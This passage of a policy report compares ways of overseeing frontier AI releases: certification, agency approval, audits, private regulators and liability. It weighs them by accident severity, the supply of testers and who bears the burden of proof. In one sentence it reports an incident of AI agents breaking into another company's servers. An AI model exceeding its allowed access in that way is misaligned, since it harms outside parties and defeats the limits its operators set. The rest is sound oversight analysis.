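| What stops a release | No certificate, no sale | The agency refuses approval | Nothing, unless a law or customers demand a good result | The private regulator's own rules and penalties | Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity |
| How fast rules can change | Slowly: a standard can take two years | Quickly if the agency may set its own tests, slowly if they are in law | Quickly for audit methods, more slowly for the overseer's rules | Quickly for methods, slowly for the goals | Slowly: new laws and court rulings take years |
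| Expertise needed | Assessors, and national authorities able to judge them | A full testing staff in government | Private auditors, and a smaller public team to inspect them | Private regulators, and officials able to measure outcomes | Few officials, but expert witnesses after an accident |

### What the choice depends on

The best form of oversight depends mostly on how bad an accident could be. If the worst case resembles the known incidents of 2026, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's servers, victims can sue and the developer can pay. Disclosure and liability would then cover most of the problem at little cost. But if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, damages paid afterwards are no substitute for stopping the release. No such attack has happened, so the evidence for that danger comes from trials and expert judgement. That evidence is uncertain,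 but a court cannot reverse the harm if the danger turns out to be real.

The choice between public and private assessors depends largely on whether the government can recruit good testers and on how many developers there are. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit them, but CAISI's budget and the EU's 36-person team show that governments often do not. One well-funded agency could run the most dangerous tests itself if there were five developers. If there were fifty, it would need private assessors, and how well it supervised them would matter more than how good its own testers were.

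Stein and colleagues' division of labour fits this evidence reasonably well, because it concentrates scarce public experts on the tests that need secret information. Nobody has tried it in frontier AI, or compared public and private assessors on the same models. An agency could make that comparison cheaply by repeating a few of a private firm's tests without telling the firm which ones.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than who runs the tests. Medicine law and the CRA put it on the company, while the July version of the FRONTIER Act makes the government prove that a model is dangerous. The difference is small for a bicycle helmet, because laboratory tests nearly always give a clear result. When results are as imprecise as those of Anthropic's 2025 weapons-planning trial, a developer might never release a model it had to prove safe, while the government might never be able to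 stop a release if it had to prove danger first.
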